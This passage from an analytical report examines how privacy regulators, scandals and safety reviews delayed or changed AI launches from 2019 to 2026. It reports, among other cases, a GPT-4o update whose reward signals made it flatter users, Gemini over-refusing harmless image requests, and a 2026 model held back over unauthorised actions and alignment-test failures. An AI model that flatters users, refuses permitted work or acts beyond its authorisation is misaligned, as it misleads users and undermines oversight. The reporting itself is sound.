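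Some of these products also reached the public in stages. Microsoft gave Copilot Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In May 2026 it offered Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions, only to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft presents both limited releases as ways to find problems before a wider release. Software companies release products in stages for ordinary commercial reasons too, so the three months between Cowork's two releases should not all be attributed to the review. The case studies show that reviewers can still change a product, but they are weak evidence on whether reviewers can still stop one, because all of these products reached users.

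Google's reviews are harder to count, partly because so many of them used to be voluntary. Google (2026) describes a more systematic process, in which a launch review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves model releases, and products built on those models go through central risk reviews and several other forums. Applications therefore appear to get more regular scrutiny than they did when Bard launched. But this description does not show how often a forum has refused approval, or whether senior executives can overrule one, as they overruled reviewers in 2023.

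Google has also removed one ground on which a reviewer could object to a contract. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* reports that in February 2025 the company revised its AI principles and dropped its commitments to avoid work on weapons and surveillance. A reviewer who could once have cited a published ban on such work would now have to argue that the particular contract was harmful. Ethics staff told both groups of researchers that they tended to lose that kind of argument.

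## Privacy reviews and privacy law

Privacy reviewers in Europe usually have a fixed rule to point to, which bias reviewers often lack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since 2018, and national regulators can fine a company that breaks it or order the company to stop using people's data. Ethics staff told interviewers that legal arguments work best inside companies. If so, privacy should delay products more than any other present harm. In the best-documented AI cases, privacy concerns delayed products by between four weeks and eleven months, but the pressure that can be traced came from outside the company.

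### What an impact assessment involves

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of how a planned use of personal data could harm the people concerned. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to complete one before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if the processing uses new technology. Processing means almost anything a company does with personal data, including storing it or training a model on it.

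Some uses always need an assessment, including automated profiling that leads to important decisions about people (such as refusing a loan), large-scale use of sensitive data (such as health records), and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of other uses that need one.

The assessment must contain at least four parts. Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on users' public posts on a social network.

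1. **A description of the processing and its purpose.** The company sets out which posts it will collect and what the chatbot is for.
2. **A judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.** The company considers whether fewer posts, or posts without names, would do.
3. **The risks to people.** The chatbot might repeat something a user once wrote about an illness.
4. **The safeguards.** The company might filter out sensitive details and let users refuse.

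The company must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and in suitable cases seek the views of the people affected.

Under Article 36, the company has to consult the regulator only if the risk would remain high despite the safeguards. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 if the plan is complex, and can pause this period while it waits for information. But the company makes the first judgement about the risk, so it can launch without consulting the regulator if it concludes that its safeguards are good enough.

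A company can also write the assessment too late to affect a launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, began its assessment the following January and finished a first draft on 24 February 2023, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI argued that it had released a free research preview, had not expected a major consumer service, and came under the GDPR only once people in the EU started using it. Google similarly told reviewers that Bard was an experiment and so did not need their verdict.

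### Four cases with firm dates

| Product and place | Planned date | Actual date | Main changes | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Already available | Back on 28 April 2023 after about four weeks offline | Notices about training data, ways to object, age questions | Italian regulator, by order |
| Bard, EU | Mid-June 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Clearer privacy notices and warnings, more user controls | Irish regulator, by asking questions |
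| Meta's AI training on European users' posts | 26 June 2024 | 27 May 2025 | Better notices, an easier objection form, data filtering | Irish regulator, by request |
| Microsoft Recall, worldwide | 18 June 2024 | April 2025 | Off unless the user turns it on, stronger security | Public criticism |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry and on 30 March ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself then took ChatGPT offline in Italy (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available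 again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023).

In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, listed nine measures and offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI completed seven of them by 30 April. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. By then it had published a notice about its training data, added forms for objecting to the use of personal data, and started asking for users' ages. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and that people could send in requests in the meantime.

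ChatGPT's withdrawal in Italy was not a launch delay, because Italians had already been using it for four months. The Italian regulator needed less than a month to get changes that OpenAI had not made before the launch.

The changes lasted longer than the penalty. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU has a single lead regulator, in the country where it is based. OpenAI had no EU base when ChatGPT launched, so each country could act against it. But the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, and Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. Legal scholars quoted in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) pointed out that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had complied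 with the GDPR.

### The Irish regulator's questions

Most large technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is usually the lead privacy regulator for their products. In late May 2023 Google told the commission that Bard would be available in the EU by mid-June. The commission thought that Google's assessments did not go far enough and that information was missing, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). In June the commission told RTÉ that it had not yet had a detailed briefing or seen any supporting documents (*Data Protection Commission delays rollout of Google's 'Bard' AI tool*).

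Google postponed the release without waiting for an order. It added explanations inside the product, a more prominent warning and a fuller privacy notice, and it let users refuse human review of their conversations. It also agreed to send the regulator a report three months after the launch, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023). When Bard reached the EU on 13 July, Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) wrote in Google's announcement, *Bard's latest update*, that the company had "proactively engaged" with privacy regulators, but they did not mention the missed date.

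The delay was probably at least four weeks. Google had opened Bard to its first users on 21 March, nearly four months before the EU release, and it was already available in about 180 countries. The company attributed Europe's wait to uncertainty about GDPR compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Chatbot Bard Gets Belated European Release* (2023), so the mid-June date may already have included some delay over privacy.

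In September 2024, after Bard's postponement, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google had carried out any required impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the language model behind Bard.

Meta's delay was much longer. In March 2024 it told the Irish regulator that it planned to train its AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Training was due to start on 26 June, according to Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI, 2024). On 14 June Meta announced a pause at the Irish regulator's request. The UK regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI with user data* (2024).

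Meta called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation" in a statement quoted by Silicon Republic. Mobile World Live reported that Meta also said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the moment, because without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience".

Part of the eleven months passed while regulators worked out a common position. In September 2024, the Irish commission asked for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, and received it in December. Meta then revised its plan, which had never included private posts, and began training in May 2025. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta had given users longer notice and an easier way to object, and had added measures to remove identifying details and filter the chatbot's output.

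Meta began offering a text-only version of its AI assistant in Europe in March 2025, two months before it trained on European posts. Meta evidently did not need those posts to launch, so the stated reason for the delay explains only part of the nine-month wait after the pause, and at least some of the wait was Meta's choice.

In August 2024 the Irish regulator applied to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no lead regulator had used such powers over AI before.

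The regulator can also get a product changed without any known delay. After Meta released camera glasses with Ray-Ban in 2021, the Irish commission worried that people would not notice someone filming them. The version announced in 2023 had a blinking recording light more than twice the size of the original, and better protection against tampering.

### Microsoft postpones Recall

Microsoft's Recall regularly took pictures of a computer's screen so that the user could later search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to include a preview of it on a new line of Windows computers, Copilot+ PCs, from 18 June 2024. Security researchers objected, and one of them, Kevin Beaumont, showed that an attacker could steal a person's entire Recall history with a few lines of code, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024) recounts.

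Microsoft first announced that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on. The criticism continued, and on 13 June, five days before the release, the company postponed it. Microsoft said in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that it wanted to make sure Recall met its standards for quality and security. It said volunteer testers would get Recall "in the coming weeks". According to GeekWire, Microsoft later delayed this to October. The testers received it in November, and the wider release began in April 2025, about ten months late.

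No regulator ordered this delay, and it applied everywhere. Recall is therefore the best evidence among the four cases that concern about a present harm can make a company hold back a product it is free to sell. It is weaker evidence about internal reviews. Microsoft's reviewers may have raised the same objections before the announcement, but if they did, the company still set a date. The delay also came partly from a fear of hackers, so under a strict classification it might count as a security delay.

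### Privacy cases since 2025

Regulators have rarely imposed formal penalties over the launch of generative AI. A March 2026 commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum describes the annulled OpenAI fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about that period. But it also credits regulators with practical changes at OpenAI, Meta and X without a lasting fine.

The main market exclusion in 2025 involved DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot downloaded millions of times within days. Early that year, the Italian regulator, the Garante, restricted the two companies behind it from processing Italian users' data (Garante, 2026). The restriction still applied in March 2026, so it has lasted far longer than the ban on ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the restriction to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements, whereas OpenAI had offered to meet the Garante within days.

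Other cases ended in small changes. Meta consulted the Irish regulator about using facial recognition to detect scam adverts that show celebrities' faces, and agreed to explain more clearly which images it processed, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

Such contact is routine. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 352 supervisory contacts with technology companies that year, 200 begun by the regulator and 152 by the companies. These figures cover all kinds of products, and the commission does not report how many of the contacts delayed a launch.

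### Meta automates its own reviews

Most of a company's privacy reviews, unlike regulators' cases, are not public. The best recent evidence about them comes from internal Meta documents obtained by the broadcaster NPR. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The assessments covered privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false information.

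Before the change, human assessors had to approve an update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

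Current and former staff objected. One former executive said that if the process meant more launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", it would increase risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how fast they launch. He accepted that automation could streamline reviews, but thought that pushing it too far would lower their quality.

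Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. This answer does not fit the documents very well, because they show that Meta was considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people, violent content and AI safety. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that runs these reviews and told staff that it needed fewer people there with more automation.

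This is better evidence for step 3 of the critique than any of the regulators' cases, because Meta did it by choice and partly to launch products faster. It doesn't show that Meta favored catastrophic-risk work, since AI safety was among the areas it considered automating. Automation also doesn't always weaken reviews. If 90% of updates really are trivial, human reviewers could spend more time on the rest, provided that Meta keeps enough reviewers and the questionnaire identifies the projects that need them.

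The law affected the change unevenly. Meta told staff that its European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data in the EU, so European users might keep more of the old protection. But Meta automated its privacy reviews in the United States although a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to carry them out, so a legal duty to hold a review does not guarantee that someone with the power to refuse approval will conduct it.

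### Comparing a regional delay with a worldwide one

Three of the four dated cases affected only Europe or only Italy. A simple way to compare them with a worldwide delay is to multiply the length of each delay by the share of the world's population it affected. The EU has about 450 million people, or 5.5% of the world's population, and Italy has about 0.7%.

- ChatGPT's 29 days offline in Italy come to 29 × 0.007, or 0.2 days worldwide, which is about five hours.
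- Bard's 28-day delay comes to 28 × 0.055, or about a day and a half.
- The 335-day delay to Meta's training comes to 335 × 0.055, or about 18 days.

By this measure, a three-week worldwide hold on a major model would outweigh all three. But Europeans are richer than the world average, and advertisers pay more to reach them. If the EU supplied a fifth of a product's revenue, a 335-day delay there would lose about as much revenue as a 67-day delay worldwide. Recall's delay was worldwide but affected only people who bought a new type of computer, so its ten-month length is also a poor guide to its cost.

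A regional delay can have wider effects when the fix is hard to confine to one region. Meta had little reason to make a separate version of its glasses for Europe with a larger recording light. Changes to notices and objection forms are much easier to limit to one region. OpenAI's new form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, for example, was for people in the EU.

A company also loses less by waiting when the delay is limited to one region. Google could keep improving Bard with users in 180 countries while it answered questions from Ireland's data protection regulator, whereas a company that holds back a model everywhere gets no revenue from it and learns nothing from ordinary users.

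### Delays a company cannot refuse

These cases fit Step 1 of the critique well, that people working on near-term harms ask for changes to products about to ship. Regulators or critics intervened in the last weeks before the planned dates for Bard, Meta's training and Recall. The cases are harder to use as support for Step 3, which concerns the work companies choose to keep, because a company's compliance with a regulator doesn't show how much it minds the delay.

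Google accepted a four-week delay without public complaint, while Meta protested against a pause of unknown length. TikTok had more at stake and went to court. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission ordered it to bring its transfers of European users' data to China into line with the law within six months, or suspend them. TikTok argued that complying would cost billions of dollars and require relocating thousands of staff. In November the High Court put the orders on hold pending TikTok's appeal, and the commission has since taken that decision to the Supreme Court. The dispute was not about an AI launch, but it fits the idea that companies resist more when they have more to lose.

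A fair comparison would match voluntary privacy delays with voluntary catastrophic-risk delays, and imposed delays with imposed ones, such as any that followed US government pressure over a model's release. Otherwise the GDPR could make privacy work look more disruptive simply because Europe had a law on personal data years before most countries had rules on dangerous AI capabilities. Of the four dated cases, only the Recall delay was clearly voluntary, though Microsoft acted after a public outcry.

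## Products changed or withdrawn over harms to present users

Microsoft postponed Recall before most people could use it. Between 2024 and 2026, Google, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI also changed or held back products because of harm to users, or to people whose pictures or voices the products could copy. Most of these changes came after release, so they did not delay a launch. Depending on the case, the company lost a feature, a group of users or almost nothing.

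### Voice cloning for selected customers

OpenAI's Voice Engine imitates a person's speech from a 15-second recording. The company developed it in late 2022 and began testing it privately with partners a year later. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (29 March 2024), OpenAI said it would "preview but not widely release" the technology, and mentioned the danger of impersonation, particularly in an election year. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users clone their own voices.

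The pressure to hold back Voice Engine seems to have come from inside OpenAI, since the company cited its own approach to safety and its voluntary commitments, not a scandal or court case over the product. It is less clear whether OpenAI missed a planned release date. Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now* reported that the company "was all set to release" Voice Engine, but OpenAI's announcement gave no planned date and left open whether a wide release would ever happen.

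The restriction was still in place 31 months after the preview. In December 2025 Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access to Custom Voices, OpenAI's service for copying a voice, but only for "eligible customers". OpenAI's developer guide still contained that limit in late October 2026. The speaker has to record a set sentence of consent, and an organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, which requires no recording of a real person.

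OpenAI kept selling the less risky uses of the technology throughout. Voice Engine has powered a set of ready-made voices for developers since November 2023 (OpenAI, 2024), using recordings by professional actors. Microsoft sold Custom Neural Voice under similar conditions. OpenAI has probably lost sales to customers it doesn't approve, but it hasn't lost the whole product.

### Two scandals over images

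In February 2024 Google added image generation to Gemini, its chatbot formerly called Bard. About three weeks later, Gemini went viral for historically inaccurate pictures that often played down or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reported that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February.

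The failure came partly from an attempt to prevent bias. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when asked for, say, football players. The tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense, such as people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back.

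On 28 August 2024 (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*), Google announced that Gemini would start generating images of people again over the following days, first for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* describes better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The new version would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of minors.

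Google suspended one Gemini feature because of public ridicule and kept the rest of the chatbot available. The suspension lasted at least 188 days, and longer for free users. That was nearly seven times as long as Bard's delay in the EU, and the suspension also applied outside Europe.

Elon Musk's company xAI gave up much less over its chatbot Grok, which can edit photographs on the social network X. In early January 2026 people were using Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of real women and children every hour, without their consent. On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after.

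California announced an investigation on 14 January. X announced further limits late that day, according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also blocked users from generating such images from scratch, but only where they are illegal, according to the statement quoted by DW. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that the new editing block was easy to bypass.

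The first limit followed public condemnation, and the second followed government bans and an investigation. Government action probably contributed to the stricter second limit, but the limits came only five days apart, so its effect can't be separated from that of the continuing scandal. xAI had at first responded to journalists with "legacy media lies". It eventually added a filter and a paywall, and the paywall may have brought in new subscribers.

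### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts a company has given of a launch decision it regretted.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

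The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI decided not to withhold the update because of those impressions alone, and launched it, which it later described as "the wrong call".

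OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and users' feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had a working chatbot throughout, so OpenAI lost only the update. But even a few days matter for a product with 500 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gives in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

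According to OpenAI's account, the safety tests that could block a launch in April 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checked whether a release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It used tests for false information and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. Catastrophic-risk tests therefore had a more formal role in launch decisions than checks on how the model treated ordinary users, although OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of the original GPT-4o in 2024.

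That is a problem for the critique, because its step 2 is the claim that catastrophic-risk work does little to delay current launches. A critic could reply that a company risks little by letting tests block a launch if it expects its models to pass them. This is a reasonable reply, but testing it requires cases in which a model failed.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it could block one based on testers' impressions, even when trials with users looked good. If that rule had applied in April, the testers' doubts might have stopped the launch, though they were vague enough that OpenAI could still have gone ahead.

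### Restrictions on minors

Harm in a teenager's private conversations takes longer to come to light than flattery or strange pictures, which spread quickly on social media. Character.AI, the company that De Freitas and Shazeer founded after Google refused to release their chatbot, lets people talk with invented characters. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, 21 months after the boy's death and 13 months after the lawsuit. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It agreed to settle with families in January 2026.

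OpenAI restricted ChatGPT for teenagers but did not withdraw it from them. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). They sued in August, and in September OpenAI released parental controls, including one that blocks access at set hours. By March 2026 the company faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had told investors that the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business.

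On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies to every user it can identify as under 18. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that this version uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. It also has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities, according to Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*.

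Elgan argued that by releasing the teen version, OpenAI effectively admitted that it knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and leaves the harmful features on for adults because they are profitable. He has a point about the chatbot's pretended feelings, which could mislead a lonely adult as easily as a teenager. His argument is weaker for limits on violent or sexual subjects, which an adult may have good reasons to discuss.

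The lawsuits probably influenced both companies, but the timing doesn't show how much. OpenAI was already consulting outside experts about parental controls in 2025, and the court case may only have sped up their release. Character.AI clearly made the bigger change, because it removed its main activity for a whole age group, whereas OpenAI added filters and controls.

### ChatGPT's postponed adult mode

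In October 2025, while OpenAI was adding protections for teenagers, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that verified adults would be allowed to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) made clear that the council would only advise: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

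In December, OpenAI moved the launch of its erotic mode to the first quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously opposed the plan when briefed in January. The members thought erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access them. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it meant to go ahead.

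Employees also raised concerns, including about compulsive use. OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed the feature, for a reason she disputes. The company's age-estimation system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have let about 12 million of them use the feature.

In early March, OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode again. Its spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users", such as making the chatbot more intelligent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. Criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive, according to heise online's summary of the story,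 *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*.

The Next Web's account of the same report adds two practical reasons: models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

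By then adult mode was about nine months late, one of the longer launch delays linked to a present harm. It is hard to say how much of the delay the warnings caused. The council's unanimous opposition did not stop the plan in January. OpenAI shelved it after technical problems had persisted and investors had objected. That same week, it closed Sora, a video app that used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. OpenAI was cutting side projects and might have cut adult mode anyway.

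The episode partly fits step 3 of the critique, because objections about present harm succeeded once people with money at stake thought the feature was worth little. Altman had disagreed, suggesting that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

### What the companies lost

| Product | What prompted the change | When it came | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine | Internal concern about misuse | Before a wide release | Sales to customers it does not approve |
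| Gemini's images of people | Public scandal | About three weeks after launch | One feature for six months |
| GPT-4o update | Users' feedback and internal monitoring | Three to four days after the rollout began | One update |
| Character.AI | A death, lawsuits, press reports and regulators' questions | 21 months after the death | Its main activity, for under-18s |
| ChatGPT for minors | A death and lawsuits | First controls five months after the death | No feature withdrawn; filters and controls added |
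| ChatGPT's adult mode | Advisers, staff, investors and technical problems | Before launch | At least nine months of launch time |
| Grok's image editing | Public scandal, then governments | 9 and 14 January 2026 | Free access to image tools; filters added |

Companies acted fastest when anyone could see the harm and post a picture of it. They took months when the evidence was in private conversations, which a family might find only after a death. They also acted faster when the change was easy to make. OpenAI still had the old version of GPT-4o and could restore it in a day, while Google had to rebuild a feature.

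Voice Engine and adult mode are the only two of the seven cases in which a company clearly held back a product before launch, and neither was a main product. Nobody delayed ChatGPT or Gemini itself. Step 1 of the critique, that near-term harm work asks for changes to products about to ship, therefore describes these cases less well than it describes the ethics reviews of 2020 or the European privacy cases. Much of the work on present harms had moved to the period after launch, when it could still lead a company to withdraw a feature but could no longer delay the release.

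### Whether the companies could have acted sooner

A long list of corrections may mean that the people working on present harms had too little power before launch, even though it can also make a company look responsive. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to a favourable user trial. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its release approval process.

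Companies reply that some harms appear only when very many people use a product, which is likely to be true of rare failures. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a company that tests 10,000 conversations before launch has about a 1% chance of seeing even one failure (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000). If 500 million people then have one conversation each in the first week, about 500 of those conversations will go badly wrong.

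People also change how they use a product. OpenAI said that in 2025 many users had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A test designed around earlier uses could have missed the risks of this new one.

This reply is strongest for the harm to vulnerable users, which may develop over weeks of conversation. It is weak for Grok, whose failure was common, producing thousands of images an hour, and a tester could have found it by asking for one. Google could probably have found Gemini's problem with a few dozen requests for historical scenes. With GPT-4o, a small trial with real users misled OpenAI because the users enjoyed the flattery, and the experts who noticed something wrong had no measurement to support them.

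In October 2026, less than two months after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk. The group had tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI could have commissioned such testing before the release.

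## Models delayed, restricted or cancelled over catastrophic risk

Harm to present users led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o and shelve ChatGPT's adult mode, but nobody has reported that it kept the company's main model from the public. In 2026, concern about catastrophic risk kept the main models of both OpenAI and Anthropic from the public. These delays are the main evidence against step 2 of the critique, which claims that catastrophic-risk work concerns future systems and so does little to delay current launches.

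A developer can hold a model back at several stages. In pretraining, which can take months, the model learns from a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff then start using the model, and selected customers may get early access before general release.

A hold on general release keeps a finished product from paying customers, so it is the most direct test of step 2. A hold on training delays every later stage, but the developer may make up some of the time, and outsiders seldom know the planned launch date. A restriction on one use, such as finding software flaws, leaves the model on sale for other uses.

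### Early cases, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. On 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

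People often cite GPT-2 as the first language model that a company thought too dangerous to release. OpenAI delayed it over risks such as spam and impersonation, which usually hurt a few people at a time, so the case belongs mainly with work on near-term harms, as voice cloning does. GPT-2 was also a free research release, so OpenAI had no sales to lose by waiting.

Anthropic probably lost more by delaying Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022 and, by its own account a year later, chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, nine to twelve months after training it. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took the lead in the market. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.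 The 2022 decision may be the most expensive example.

Google had also held back a chatbot in the same years, partly over fairness and safety, and it too lost its lead to OpenAI. So work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk may each have contributed to a very costly delay before 2023. But neither Google nor Anthropic had announced a launch date, and nobody can know whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT if it had been released in summer 2022.

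OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It said it had spent more than six months making the model safer. Outside experts tested, among other things, whether GPT-4 could help with chemical or biological weapons. But OpenAI also used those months to reduce false and biased answers and make the model better at following instructions, which customers want anyway. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4 in February. Catastrophic-risk tests therefore delayed the release by at most seven months, and perhaps by much less.

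The earliest case with a missed date came in July 2025, when OpenAI was about a week from releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman postponed it for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and said he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas it could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because that model ran on its own servers.

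The delay had no set end date but lasted about three weeks. Before releasing the model on 5 August, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Because the model was free, the delay cost OpenAI little direct revenue.

Between 2023 and 2025, there was little public evidence against step 2, because developers had waited a long time only in cases where no launch date was known.

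### The cases of 2026

| Model | What the company held back | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | 7 April to 9 June, when Fable 5 replaced it for the public | Hacking ability |
| GPT-5.6 | General release | Some weeks, until 9 July | US government's concern about cyberattacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Certain training, then general release, then advanced hacking uses | Summer to early September; limits on use continued after release | Misuse for hacking, and unauthorised actions by the model |
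| GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | Planned for October, cancelled on 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release | Autumn, with no end date | Filters against misuse not good enough |
| Anthropic's next-generation model | Pretraining | November to January 2027 at the earliest | Security and alignment |

### Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. Without human help, Mythos could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that this skill helps people defend software but could speed up attacks if everyone had it. The company therefore gave Mythos to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. There were about 50 partners,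 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

Anthropic had already held the model back once, because it worried that an early version might damage the company's own systems. For the first time, it carried out a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

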